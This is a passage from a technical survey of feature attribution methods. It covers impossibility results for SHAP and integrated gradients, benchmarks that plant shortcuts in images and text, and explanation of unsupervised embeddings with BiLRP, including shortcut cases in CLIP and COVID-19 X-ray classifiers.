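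For *x* ≥ 0, model A returns *x*. Model B returns 4*x* until *x* reaches 0.5 and 3 − 2*x* after that, so it rises to 2 and then falls. Model C returns 10|*x* − 0.5| − 5, so it falls to −5 and then rises. A network with two rectifier units can compute any of them. The reference input is 0, and the input to explain is *x* = 1.

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 0.5 | Output at 1 | Output at 1.1 | Attribution of *x* | Slope at 1 |
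|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | −2 |
| C | 0 | −5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 10 |

When a model has only one variable, any method that satisfies completeness, such as SHAP or integrated gradients, must attribute to that variable the whole difference between the output at 1 and the output at 0. The attribution of *x* is therefore 1 in both model A and model B. But raising *x* from 1 to 1.1 raises A's output by 0.1 and lowers B's by 0.2, so an applicant scored by model B who increased *x* because of its positive attribution would lose points. In model C the attribution is zero, although the output is ten times as sensitive to *x* as in model A.

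### What completeness and linearity require

When there are many reference inputs, completeness uses their average output. Writing φ<sub>*i*</sub>(*f*) for the attribution of variable *i* in model *f*, and *x*′ for a reference input, it requires

$$\sum_i \phi_i(f) = f(x) - \operatorname{mean}_{x'} f(x')$$

Attribution requires a comparison with a reference. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) proves this with a model that returns 5 for every input. No variable has any effect, so every attribution should be zero, but without a reference the attributions would have to add up to 5.

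Linearity is a rule for models that are sums of other models. If a lender combines models *f* and *g* with weights α and β, the attributions must combine in the same way:

$$\phi_i(\alpha f + \beta g) = \alpha\,\phi_i(f) + \beta\,\phi_i(g)$$

Linearity is convenient in practice because a program can calculate SHAP values for each tree in a boosted-tree model and add them up. Integrated gradients and SHAP satisfy both linearity and completeness. The plain gradient satisfies linearity but not completeness, as the function *ab* showed earlier.

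For a model with two variables, completeness alone fixes only the total of the attributions. Linearity helps to fix each variable's share. Suppose one model computes A(*a*) + B(*b*). Integrated gradients, and SHAP with independent replacement, give a variable no attribution for a term that does not depend on it, so at (1, 1), with the reference (0, 0), each variable gets 1. Each variable also gets 1 in the model B(*a*) + A(*b*). Yet raising *a* slightly from this point raises the output of one model and lowers the output of the other, and raising *b* slightly does the reverse.

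Many users would expect a variable with no effect anywhere near the case to get an attribution of zero. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* proves that this rule also conflicts with completeness, so no method can satisfy both. Suppose a model returns 1 for every input close to the case and 0 for the reference. No small change to any variable has an effect, so every attribution should be zero, but completeness requires the attributions to add up to 1.

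### Why no test can do better than guessing

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; final version in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, January 2024) turns examples of this kind into a general theorem. It treats the use of an attribution as a hypothesis test. Someone wants to answer a yes-or-no question about a model, such as whether raising *x* by up to 0.1 raises the output. They see only the attributions and apply a rule to them, such as answering "yes" whenever the attribution of *x* is positive. The rule may involve chance.

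A rule should be right often when the true answer is "yes" and also when it is "no". Anyone can do well on one of the two. A person who ignores the attributions and says "yes" 70% of the time will be right 70% of the time about models for which the answer is "yes", and 30% of the time about the others. The two rates add up to 1, as they do for any way of guessing. The theorem states that no rule based on complete and linear attributions can guarantee a higher sum:

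$$\min_{\text{yes-models}} P(\text{says yes}) \;+\; \min_{\text{no-models}} P(\text{says no}) \;\le\; 1$$

Each minimum is the rule's success rate on the model where it does worst.

The proof for one variable needs only models A and B. The correct answer is "yes" for A and "no" for B. Their attributions are identical, so any rule based on attributions must give the answer "yes" with the same probability, *q*, for both. The rule is correct for A with probability *q* and for B with probability 1 − *q*, so the two probabilities add up to 1. Using the output as well would not help, because both models return 1 for the case.

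Bilodeau and colleagues need two assumptions to extend this beyond two hand-picked models. First, the class of possible models must be rich enough to include functions that behave in a chosen way near the case and vary as required elsewhere. The class of piecewise linear functions, which rectifier networks compute, is rich enough. Second, the question must concern only a neighbourhood of the case, and at least one reference input must lie outside it.

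The proof then takes any function whose behaviour near the case makes the answer "yes" and any function whose behaviour there makes it "no". Changes outside this neighbourhood don't affect the answer, so one can raise or lower each function there until its average output over the reference inputs gives the desired attribution. For several variables, one builds each model as a sum of one-variable functions and adjusts each function separately. This gives a "yes" model and a "no" model with identical attributions, and the argument about *q* applies again.

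The attributions depend on the reference input. If the reference were 0.95 instead of 0, the attribution would be the change in output between 0.95 and 1, which is 0.05 for A and −0.1 for B, so its sign would distinguish the two models. A reference close to the case makes attributions more useful for questions about small changes, but useless for explaining how the case differs from a typical one.

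Caraker and colleagues wrongly describe this result as proof that completeness and linearity "cannot coexist". Integrated gradients has both properties. The result applies to methods with both, and shows that their attributions can be insufficient to answer a question about a model's local behaviour.

### Where the theorem stops

The theorem concerns guarantees that must hold for every model in a class, so it no longer applies when the class is small. If someone knows that a lender uses a scorecard, a positive attribution for a variable above its reference value proves that the variable's weight is positive, so raising the variable must raise the score. Someone who cannot rule out model B cannot draw this conclusion.

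Trained networks may behave more simply than model B. Søgaard observed that they often compute nearly linear functions, and a function that is nearly linear between the reference and the case can't change direction as sharply as B does. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also tested networks trained on eight datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients again often did little better than guessing when used to answer questions about the networks' behaviour. So the problem also occurs in functions that weren't designed to cause it, although eight datasets can't show how common it is.

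The theorem does not apply to plain gradients because they are not complete. At *x* = 1 the slopes are 1 for A, −2 for B and 10 for C, which correctly give the effect of a tiny change in each model. Bilodeau and colleagues show that this advantage is limited to tiny changes. A model's output could have a slope of 1 at *x* = 1, start falling steeply at 1.01 and be far below its starting value by 1.1.

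In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) asked how much an explanation narrows down the possible models. They take all the functions in a class that give the observed output for a case, then keep only those that would also produce the same explanation. They call the explanation informative if the remaining set is less complex than the original set, where complexity means roughly how well the functions in a set can fit random labels. A gradient is not informative for the class of all differentiable functions, because it rules out functions with a different slope at the case but the remaining functions can still take almost any values elsewhere. SHAP values are also not informative for the class of all decision trees.

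This is a demanding standard, since an explanation can fail it and still correctly answer a narrow question about one point. It is useful because it shows what else a user needs to know. Gradients become informative when the slopes and curvature have limits, and SHAP values become informative when the trees are shallow. For example, if a model has a slope of −2 at *x* = 1, and the slope can't change by more than 10 for each unit of *x*, then the output must keep falling at least until *x* = 1.2. Günther and colleagues suggest that developers disclose such limits along with the explanation, or show that the explanation holds throughout a region.

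### Running the model again

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model to find out. For example, running model B with *x* at 1 and then at 1.1 gives outputs of 1 and 0.8, so this increase in *x* lowers the output. The EU court's suggestion of telling people how a change in their data would have altered a decision calls for the same procedure.

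Questions about a range of changes take more runs, because the output could behave differently between the points tested. If 300 randomly chosen changes all raise the output, one can be 95% confident that at least 99% of the changes in the range do so, since 0.99<sup>300</sup> is about 0.05. But the remaining 1% may include the change that matters.

Rare exceptions become much harder to find as the number of variables grows. Suppose a model behaves differently only when each of 10 variables is in the upper half of its range. This happens in one of 1,024 random combinations, so it takes about 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of finding one. With 20 variables, it takes more than 3 million. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that their own procedure needs about 20,000 runs for 10 variables, and this total also grows exponentially with the number of variables.

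A lender can quickly run a credit model 20,000 times, but even a small 224 by 224 photograph has more than 50,000 pixels, and no one could search their combinations. Direct querying works for images only if the question is about a few named things, such as whether covering the optic disc changes the output.

### Planting the answer

Attribution methods are most attractive when nobody knows what to look for, but this also makes their results hard to check. Researchers therefore plant a driver in the data, such as a mark that appears only on pictures of one class, and check whether the method finds it. This test works only if the network uses the mark, and it may not if the rest of the picture also reveals the class, just as max(*a*, *b*) does not depend on *a* when *b* is 1.

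In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned labels to photographs of two similar bird species, so that nothing in the original photographs would help predict the labels. Then they altered only the photographs with a positive label, by blurring part of the image, changing its brightness or hue, or adding noise or a watermark. A network that could not detect the alteration would be right about half the time. Of 100 networks, each trained on a random pair of species and one type of alteration, 70 were right more than 95% of the time, so they must have been using the altered region.

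Almost all of the attribution should therefore fall in that region. SHAP did best of the five methods, which also included the plain gradient, Grad-CAM and LIME, but on average it placed only 69% of its attribution there. The region covered 40% of the image, so a random map would have scored 40%. The measure is somewhat harsh because it adds up absolute values, so faint noise over the rest of a photograph lowers a map's score even if its brightest area is in the right place. Still, these maps are meant to direct a person's attention, and the other 31% could easily mislead someone who did not know about the alteration.

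Zhou and colleagues ran a similar test on 12,000 beer reviews, again with random labels. They changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative, so only these words predicted the label. The network was right more than 97% of the time. Some researchers treat attention weights as a measure of each word's importance, but these words received 8.6% of the network's total attention weight, barely more than their 7.9% share of the text. The weights were almost useless for finding the words the network relied on.

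### False alarms

A method can also highlight a planted mark that the network does not use. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested for this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* by training networks with and without a shortcut, on X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. The shortcut was a hospital tag, a stripe pattern or a blurred background that appeared in only one class.

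To confirm that a network relied on the shortcut, they added it to images that the network had assigned to other classes. They counted the network as reliant if more than 85% of these images switched to the class associated with the shortcut. They used a network as a normal one if fewer than 10% switched, for every class and all three shortcuts. This direct querying works because the experimenters know what to add.

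They then compared the heatmaps for tagged images with an ideal map that highlights only the tag. Their similarity score is close to 0 for unrelated images and 1 for identical ones. A useful method should score high for networks that rely on the tag and low for normal ones.

| Method | Hand X-rays, reliant network | Hand X-rays, normal network | Dogs, reliant network | Dogs, normal network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
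| Plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad (gradient averaged over noisy copies) | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The scores for reliant networks are less impressive when compared with the scores for normal networks. On the dog photographs, the plain gradient's maps resembled the ideal map slightly more when the network did not rely on the tag. Guided backpropagation had the highest scores for both kinds of network, which fits the earlier finding that its maps trace sharp edges whatever the network has learned. None of the methods reliably revealed when a network relied on a blurred background.

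Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to rate how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). They warned some participants that the classifier might rely on a shortcut. Participants who had no warning gave the classifier that did rely on one a median rating of 4 when they saw no explanation, and 3 when they saw any of three kinds of explanation, including SmoothGrad heatmaps. The explanations made people more cautious but did not lead them to reject the classifier.

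Only one group had a median below 3. Its members knew about possible shortcuts and used TCAV, which measures how strongly an output depends on a concept the user supplies. They gave the reliant classifier a 2 and the normal one a 3. But TCAV can test for a hospital tag only if the user thinks to look for one, so it would not have helped with a shortcut nobody suspected.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, by contrast, that some explanations may help detect unknown shortcuts. The results from Adebayo and colleagues do not rule this out. On hand X-rays without the tag, the gradient maps of reliant and normal networks had a similarity of only 0.37, so the two kinds of network produce different maps. However, a developer with only one network has no normal network to compare it with.

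### Missing cues and hand-built networks

A network can also base its output on the absence of something, such as a watermark. An absent watermark leaves nothing in the photograph for a heatmap to highlight, and Zhou and colleagues found that heatmaps detected a watermark's presence better than its absence.

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (October 2026) found the same asymmetry with text. It used 100 pairs of texts that differed by one small edit, and tested how well attributions separated the learned features affected by the edit from randomly chosen ones. When the edit inserted a cue, the AUC was 0.79 for SHAP and 0.61 for the weights of a probe. When the edit removed a cue, the AUCs were 0.52 and 0.50, which is close to chance. The output moved in the expected direction in only 70% of insertions and 77% of removals, but this can't explain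 the asymmetry because the removals worked more often.

Setting a network's weights by hand is another way to be certain of what it uses. *XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) provides a collection of such networks, each with one kind of behaviour, such as one variable changing another's weight or cancelling its effect. One test uses a variable for which zero is an important value. For example, a heart rate of zero should matter greatly to a model that predicts heart disease, but an attribution method that uses zero as its reference will give it an attribution of zero, just as it would a black pixel when the reference is a black image. The tests also exposed a discrepancy in how a popular software library implements attribution.

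Even when the mechanism is known, someone has to decide what the correct attributions are. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) define them by intervention in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*. They use silhouettes of artificial birds, and the true importance of a wing or beak is the drop in the network's output when they remove it. The training images include birds with missing parts, so removing a part does not produce an unfamiliar picture. They also convert the birds' outlines into sequences of numbers and generate tables with three variables, each with 101 possible values from 0 to 1. In the tables, a variable's true importance is the drop in output when its value falls by one step (0.01).

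Tests of nine attribution methods, including SHAP, LIME and integrated gradients, found significant limitations. Some of the errors may arise because the methods and the tables define importance differently. For model B at *x* = 1, lowering *x* by 0.01 raises the output from 1 to 1.02, so the true importance of *x* is −0.02 by the tables' definition. With a reference of 0, SHAP and integrated gradients give it an importance of 1. Both values are correct, but only −0.02 shows the effect of a small change in *x*.

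## Image models trained without labels

The attributions described so far explain a single number with a known meaning, such as a credit risk or a score for "male". An image model trained without labels instead returns an embedding, which may contain thousands of numbers with no known meaning, so a user does not know which one to ask about. *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) contrasts this with a model that predicts a patient's risk of dying from prostate cancer with and without treatment. A doctor can ask which variables raise either risk, or which ones affect the difference between them.

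### Learning from pairs of pictures

SimCLR, a widely used training method, takes two random crops of the same photograph, changes their colours, blurs them, and computes an embedding for each. Training makes the two embeddings more similar to each other and less similar to the embeddings of other photographs. The usual measure of similarity is the dot product *z*·*z*′, which multiplies the matching numbers in two embeddings and adds up the products. Many methods of this kind minimise a quantity such as

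$$-\log \frac{e^{z\cdot z'/\tau}}{e^{z\cdot z'/\tau} + \sum_i e^{z\cdot z_i/\tau}}$$

where *z* and *z*′ are the embeddings of the two crops, the *z*<sub>*i*</sub> are those of other photographs, and τ is a constant. The fraction is close to 1 when a crop is much more similar to its partner than to anything else.

Barlow Twins also compares altered copies of a photograph, but uses a different method to prevent the network from giving every picture the same embedding. OpenAI's CLIP learns from pictures on the internet and the texts that accompany them. One network computes embeddings for pictures and another for texts, and training makes each picture's embedding similar to that of its own text. People wrote those texts, but not as labels for a task, so researchers often count CLIP as unsupervised.

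Developers then reuse the trained network, as with the foundation models for chest X-rays. They train a small classifier on its embeddings, which takes far fewer labelled examples than training a whole network.

### Rotating an embedding

Suppose a tiny X-ray model has two input variables, the brightness *t* of text printed in the corner and the strength *s* of a shadow on the lung. Its embedding is (3*t* + *s*, *s*), so the second number seems to measure the shadow. Rotating every embedding by 45 degrees turns (*u*, *v*) into ((*u* − *v*)/√2, (*u* + *v*)/√2), so the new embedding is approximately (2.12*t*, 2.12*t* + 1.41*s*). Its first number measures only the text, and neither number measures only the shadow.

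| | Original embedding | Rotated embedding |
|---|---|---|
| X-ray P (*t* = 1, *s* = 1) | (4, 1) | (2.12, 3.54) |
| X-ray Q (*t* = 1, *s* = 2) | (5, 2) | (2.12, 4.95) |
| Similarity of P and Q | 20 + 2 = 22 | 4.5 + 17.5 = 22 |

The similarity is the same because a rotation preserves all lengths and angles. If *U* is the matrix that performs the rotation, then *U*<sup>T</sup>*U* is the identity, and

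$$(Uz)\cdot(Uz') = z^{\mathsf T}U^{\mathsf T}U z' = z\cdot z'$$

The training formula above contains only similarities, so it gives both versions the same value. A linear classifier also does equally well with both, since its weights can be rotated to match. A single number in an embedding may therefore have no meaning, although the design of a network can favour some directions. For example, a layer that ends in rectifiers has no negative outputs, which rules out many rotations. A researcher who wants to interpret one number has to show that it has a meaning.

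### Why unlabelled data do not reveal their causes

A more ambitious approach is to train a model in which every number in the embedding has a meaning. Researchers assume that a few independent factors, such as the size, position and colour of an object, produced each picture. If the embedding represented each factor with one number, the network would be much easier to explain.

Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999), in *Nonlinear independent component analysis*, showed that independence is not enough to identify the factors. If the factors can combine in any way to produce the data, there are always infinitely many solutions. For example, two independent factors can explain people's heights and weights: height, and each person's weight percentile among people of the same height. This percentile is independent of height because it is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 at every height, and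 together the two determine weight. But weight and the height percentile among people of the same weight also explain the data perfectly. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) calls it absurd that, by this criterion, any observed variable could count as one of the underlying factors.

The factors are easier to identify when the data are only weighted sums of them. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, explain that independence then identifies the factors, apart from their order and scale, as long as they do not follow bell curves. This is how software can separate mixed signals into their original sources. Independent factors that follow bell curves of equal width look the same after any rotation, so the earlier ambiguity returns.

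Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that for any set of independent factors with a smooth enough distribution, one can construct other factors that produce exactly the same pictures. These can be constructed so that a change to any one of the original factors changes all the new ones. Someone who sees only the pictures cannot tell which set is the real one. One such construction converts each factor to a score on a bell curve, rotates the scores, and converts the results back. Suppose a shape is of median size and at the 84th percentile of position, so its scores are 0 and 1. A 45-degree rotation gives −0.71 and 0.71, which are the 24th and 76th percentiles. If the shape then moves to the median position without changing size, both new factors move to the 50th percentile.

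Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods intended to separate factors and seven sets of simple images whose true factors they knew. The random seed and the training settings mattered more than the choice of method, so a good result was partly luck. They also found no reliable way to pick out the good models without using the true factors, which is a practical problem as well as a theoretical one because people who need to recover the factors don't already know them.

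### Assumptions that make recovery possible

Extra structure in the data can remove the ambiguity. In a video, an object's position should be independent of its colour a second earlier as well as its colour now. Each such time lag adds a condition that false factors are unlikely to meet. Another recorded variable, such as the country or patient that each case comes from, can also remove the ambiguity, as Hyvärinen and colleagues explain. If the factors are distributed differently in each country, they have to be independent within each one. The basic proof requires more groups, such as countries or patients, than factors, and the groups must differ enough. Even then, the order of the recovered factors is arbitrary, and in the simplest models only their squares can be recovered.

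One can also restrict how the factors combine, but too strong a restriction excludes real images. For example, if the combination must preserve lengths and angles everywhere, it can only be a rotation, reflection or shift, or some mix of these, and real images are more complicated than that. *Generalizing Nonlinear ICA Beyond Structural Sparsity* (2023) discusses the milder assumption that the factors influence the observed variables in a sufficiently sparse pattern. This needs no extra recorded variable, but the paper acknowledges that the assumption has practical limits. Two leading proofs that do use an extra variable guarantee recovery only as the amount of data grows without limit, and do not establish how much data is enough, according to *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026).

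Pairs of altered pictures can also supply the missing information. Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues (2021) proved in *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process* that SimCLR-style training recovers the true factors up to a rotation. The proof assumes that the factors are spread evenly over a sphere, that altering a picture changes them by similar amounts in every direction, and that each picture is compared with an unlimited number of others. In their experiments, the result held approximately even when the data violated some of these assumptions.

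Real training often severely violates the assumptions used to prove that a model can recover the factors behind its images. Rusak, Reizinger and colleagues (2024) point out in *InfoNCE* that a crop may contain only a few pixels of the original picture, so some factors change far more than others. They devised a training objective that allows for this and recovered information that ordinary training had lost, but classifiers that used the embeddings became less accurate.

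These results concern the factors that produced the images. They do not rule out explaining what a particular network computes, as long as the question does not depend on what an individual number in the embedding means.

### Attributing the whole embedding

Crabbé and van der Schaar ask which input variables matter for the embedding as a whole. To explain picture *x*, they keep its embedding *f*(*x*) fixed and measure how similar the embedding of any other picture *y* is to it:

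$$g_x(y) = f(x)\cdot f(y)$$

This function returns a single number, so SHAP, integrated gradients and other linear attribution methods can explain it at *y* = *x*. For X-ray P in the example, whose embedding is (4, 1), the function is 4(3*t* + *s*) + *s* = 12*t* + 5*s*. With a reference input of zeros, the attributions are 12 for the text and 5 for the shadow, and rotating the embeddings changes neither value.

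If the attribution method satisfies completeness, the attributions add up to the squared length of the embedding minus the value of *g*<sub>*x*</sub> for the reference input. Here, the attributions 12 and 5 add up to 17, and the squared length is 4² + 1² = 17. As with models A and B in the previous section, these attributions do not show how the embedding responds to a small change in the input.

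The formula also weights each number in the embedding by its own value. Crabbé and van der Schaar consider this reasonable because a unit with an output of zero is inactive. But a unit may be inactive because something is missing from the picture, and the method then ignores that unit. Heatmaps for ordinary classifiers have similar trouble showing the effect of a missing watermark.

To test the method, Crabbé and van der Schaar used three networks, for handwritten digits, heartbeat recordings and small photographs. They replaced the input variables that had the highest attributions and measured how far the embedding moved. It moved much further than when they replaced random variables, and furthest when the attributions came from integrated gradients. This shows that the attributions contain information about what affects the embedding, although some of the movement may occur because a picture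 with missing pixels is unlike anything in the training data.

The researchers also compared networks trained on the same digits for different tasks, such as removing noise or filling in a missing part. The correlation between the networks' heatmaps was only 0.31 to 0.44, so the training task strongly influenced which pixels mattered. A network trained with labels differed from the others about as much as they differed from one another.

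Another experiment used networks designed to make each number in the embedding represent a different factor. It was hard to tell from a number's heatmap which factor the number represented. The same number could respond to the inside of one square and only to the edges of a very similar one. Strengthening the separation between factors made the heatmaps slightly less alike for digits and more alike for simple shapes. Crabbé and van der Schaar suggest that this is because different factors can depend on the same pixels. The edges of a shape, for example, show both its size and its position.

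### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Explaining why a model treats two pictures as similar is often more useful than explaining one embedding. The main method for this builds on layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts from an output and passes it back through the network, one layer at a time. Each unit divides its share among the units below it in proportion to what they contributed. If unit *j* has the output *a*<sub>*j*</sub> and is connected to unit *k* above it by the weight *w*<sub>*jk*</sub>, its share is

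$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{\sum_{i} a_{i} w_{ik}}\,R_k$$

The shares that reach the input variables are the attributions.

Contributions with opposite signs can make this rule unstable. Suppose two units contribute 10 and −9 to a unit whose output is 1. Their shares are also 10 and −9, both much larger in magnitude than the output they are meant to explain, and the next layer down may magnify them again. A common variant therefore increases every positive weight by a fraction γ before calculating the shares. With γ = 0.5 and positive outputs from both units, the contributions become 15 and −9, which add up to 6, so the shares shrink to 2.5 and −1.5. The resulting heatmaps are less noisy, but the user has to choose γ, and nothing in the network determines the right value.

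### Attributing a similarity to pairs of variables

Eberle, Büttner and colleagues (2020), in *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models*, extended LRP to similarities. A similarity depends on what two pictures have in common, so their method, BiLRP, gives an attribution to each pair of input variables, one from each picture. It runs LRP separately for every number Φ<sub>*k*</sub> in the two embeddings, multiplies the results and adds them up:

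$$R_{ii'} = \sum_k \mathrm{LRP}_i\bigl(\Phi_k, x\bigr)\,\mathrm{LRP}_{i'}\bigl(\Phi_k, x'\bigr)$$

In the X-ray example, the first number in P's embedding is 4, of which the text contributes 3 and the shadow 1. In Q's embedding it is 5, of which the text contributes 3 and the shadow 2. The text contributes nothing to the second number, which is 1 for P and 2 for Q. Multiplying and adding gives the attribution of each pair:

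| | Text in Q | Shadow in Q |
|---|---|---|
| Text in P | 3 × 3 + 0 × 0 = 9 | 3 × 2 + 0 × 2 = 6 |
| Shadow in P | 1 × 3 + 1 × 0 = 3 | 1 × 2 + 1 × 2 = 4 |

The four attributions add up to 22, the similarity of P and Q. The largest is for the text in both X-rays, so the model treats the two patients as similar mainly because their X-rays have text in the corner. But a pair can have a large attribution even when the two things in it are different. The text in P and the shadow in Q get 6 because both raise the first number in the embedding.

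Because this model is linear, the table also gives the effect of removing the text. Removing the text from P lowers the similarity by 9 + 6 = 15, to 7. Removing the text from both X-rays lowers the similarity to 4, the part due to the two shadows.

Deep networks have no such guarantee. *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025), a survey, describes BiLRP as essentially a linear approximation of the network's computations. BiLRP also assumes that the similarity is a dot product and that doubling a layer's inputs doubles its outputs. Its attributions are certain to add up to the similarity only if no unit adds a constant to its sum, and most networks have such constants. Crabbé and van der Schaar also object that LRP can give different attributions for two networks that compute exactly the same function, if their internal steps differ.

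Eberle and colleagues tested BiLRP on a network they had trained to count how many digits match between two six-digit sequences. They therefore knew that the correct explanation should connect the matching digits. With γ set to 0.09, BiLRP came closer to that explanation than three simpler methods did. That value suited this test, but users of real networks have no known correct explanation to help them choose γ.

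VGG16, an older network trained with labels, judged successive frames of a football video similar partly because of a corner flag behind the moving player. A researcher who looked only at the similarity scores would have overestimated the network's ability to recognise a player in different positions.

### Text on chest X-rays

Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models*, used BiLRP to look for shortcuts in unsupervised models. The title refers to a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from its owner. The article also covers anomaly detectors. Its preprint, *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024), describes the experiments in detail.

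One experiment imitated the early months of the COVID-19 pandemic, when few X-rays of the disease were available. The researchers combined 2,597 X-rays that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had collected before the pandemic, all of them negative, with 535 from a GitHub collection. The GitHub X-rays came from many sources, and 342 were positive and 193 negative. The researchers used PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP trained further on medical images and captions, to turn each X-ray into an embedding. They then trained a linear classifier on these embeddings to detect COVID-19.

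| Test images | Accuracy (average for positive and negative cases) | False alarms among negative cases |
|---|---|---|
| All | 88.6% | 14% |
| GitHub images only | 75.2% | 40% |

The classifier was right about every NIH image, so all the false alarms came from the 25 negative GitHub images in the test. With so few images, the true rate of false alarms on negative GitHub images could plausibly be from about 20% to 60%. Even 20% would be a serious problem, and it is not apparent from the overall accuracy.

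For pairs of COVID-positive X-rays, BiLRP attributed much of the similarity to text and other markings on both images. Heatmaps for the classifier also highlighted markings, and evidence against COVID-19 came mainly from those in the upper right corner, which were fairly uniform in the NIH images. Kauffmann and colleagues conclude that negative GitHub images caused false alarms because their markings did not resemble those on the NIH images.

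This explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not isolate the cause. Every NIH image was negative, so any embedding that revealed an image's source would have given the classifier a shortcut, whether or not PubMedCLIP overemphasised text. The team reported no comparison with a supervised network on these X-rays and did not erase the markings to see whether the false alarms disappeared. BiLRP still found the suspicious markings without being given the images' sources, which is useful when nobody suspects a particular shortcut.

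### Garbage trucks and fishermen

The team's experiments with ordinary photographs provide stronger evidence because they include an intervention. The team trained linear classifiers to distinguish eight kinds of truck, using embeddings from CLIP, SimCLR and Barlow Twins. Using BiLRP, they found that CLIP matched two pictures of garbage trucks by a logo in the lower left corner, while SimCLR and Barlow Twins matched the trucks themselves. They then added a similar logo to all 400 test pictures. They also ran a test with 16 kinds of fish, in which many of the pictures show a person holding the fish.

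| Model | Trucks | Trucks with logo added | Fish | Fish with people | Fish without people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% | 86.5% | 83.8% | 82.5% |
| SimCLR | 74.8% | 74.5% | 82.2% | 78.6% | 78.4% |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2% | 80.2% | 83.1% | 75.6% | 81.1% |
| Supervised network | 83.8% | 83.2% | 86.2% | 84.2% | 81.9% |

Adding the logo lowered CLIP's accuracy by 4.5 percentage points and hardly changed the other models' accuracy. In more than half of its errors, CLIP now classified the picture as a garbage truck, compared with less than 15% of the errors for each of the other models. Since the logo was the only change, it must have caused the drop.

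In pictures of fish, BiLRP showed that all three unsupervised models matched pictures by the people in them. CLIP responded especially to faces, and the other two to bodies. The supervised network responded mostly to the fish. To test whether this mattered, the team selected pictures with people and gave the different kinds of fish more equal weight, so that a person in the picture no longer helped to identify the fish.

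The results for fish are less clear than those for trucks. The supervised network also lost 2 points on pictures with people and 4.3 on pictures without them, so the selection and weighting of pictures probably explain part of the drop. SimCLR did equally badly with and without people, and only Barlow Twins did much worse on pictures with people. The types of error are more consistent with the shortcut. When SimCLR and Barlow Twins were wrong about a picture with a person, more than 70% of the time they chose one of the six kinds of fish that people most often hold in these photographs. The supervised network did so 55.4% of the time.

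Kauffmann and colleagues argue that such shortcuts come less from the data than from the way the models learn. CLIP has to match pictures with texts, and a logo or a face often helps identify the right text. SimCLR and Barlow Twins have to match two crops of one photograph, and they can often do so from a person in the middle of the picture. The fish may then have little influence on the embedding. The models' different shortcuts support this argument, although CLIP also learned from different pictures than the other two. The supervised network also had the advantage of having learned from labels for the kinds of truck and fish in the test.

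### Repairing a shared model

To repair CLIP, the team removed the early-layer features that responded most strongly to text. Removing five raised the accuracy on trucks with a logo from 80.5% to 85.0%, without reducing it on the original pictures. Removing ten worked equally well, but removing 20 lowered the accuracy on both sets to 81.2%, so the method can also discard useful information. The team does not report trying this on PubMedCLIP, so it is unknown whether it would have reduced the false alarms for COVID-19.

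A flaw in a shared model can affect every classifier that uses its embeddings. A linear classifier of the kind used for the X-rays gives a new image, with the embedding *z*, a score of

$$\sum_i \alpha_i\,(z\cdot z_i) + \theta$$

where the *z*<sub>*i*</sub> are the embeddings of the training images, and training sets the weights α<sub>*i*</sub> and the constant θ. The score is therefore a weighted sum of similarities. In the small example, a new X-ray's similarity to P is 12*t* + 5*s*. If P is a positive training case with a positive weight, text in the new X-ray adds more to this part of the score than an equally strong shadow does.

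The classifier does not have to inherit the flaw. The second number in the example's embedding is just *s*, so a classifier could give all its weight to that number and ignore the text. It would probably learn to do this if text did not predict the disease in its training data. But if the shared model had discarded the shadow, no classifier could recover it from the embedding. For the same reason, fish are hard to classify from the embeddings of a model that discards most information about them.

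PubMedCLIP inherited its reliance on text from CLIP, and the COVID-19 classifier then inherited it from PubMedCLIP, according to *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models*, an article from BIFOLD, the researchers' institute in Berlin. The developers of the last system in such a chain may know nothing about the pictures and captions used to train the first.

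Pahde (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, reports finding and reducing shortcuts in more models, using four medical datasets and networks that included vision transformers, a newer design than the one Kauffmann and colleagues studied. Kauffmann and colleagues would rather repair the shared model than each classifier, because otherwise every new task needs its own repair. But the right repair depends on the task. Removing CLIP's response to text helps a classifier that should ignore logos but would presumably harm one that has to read road signs.

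## Anomaly detectors and clusters

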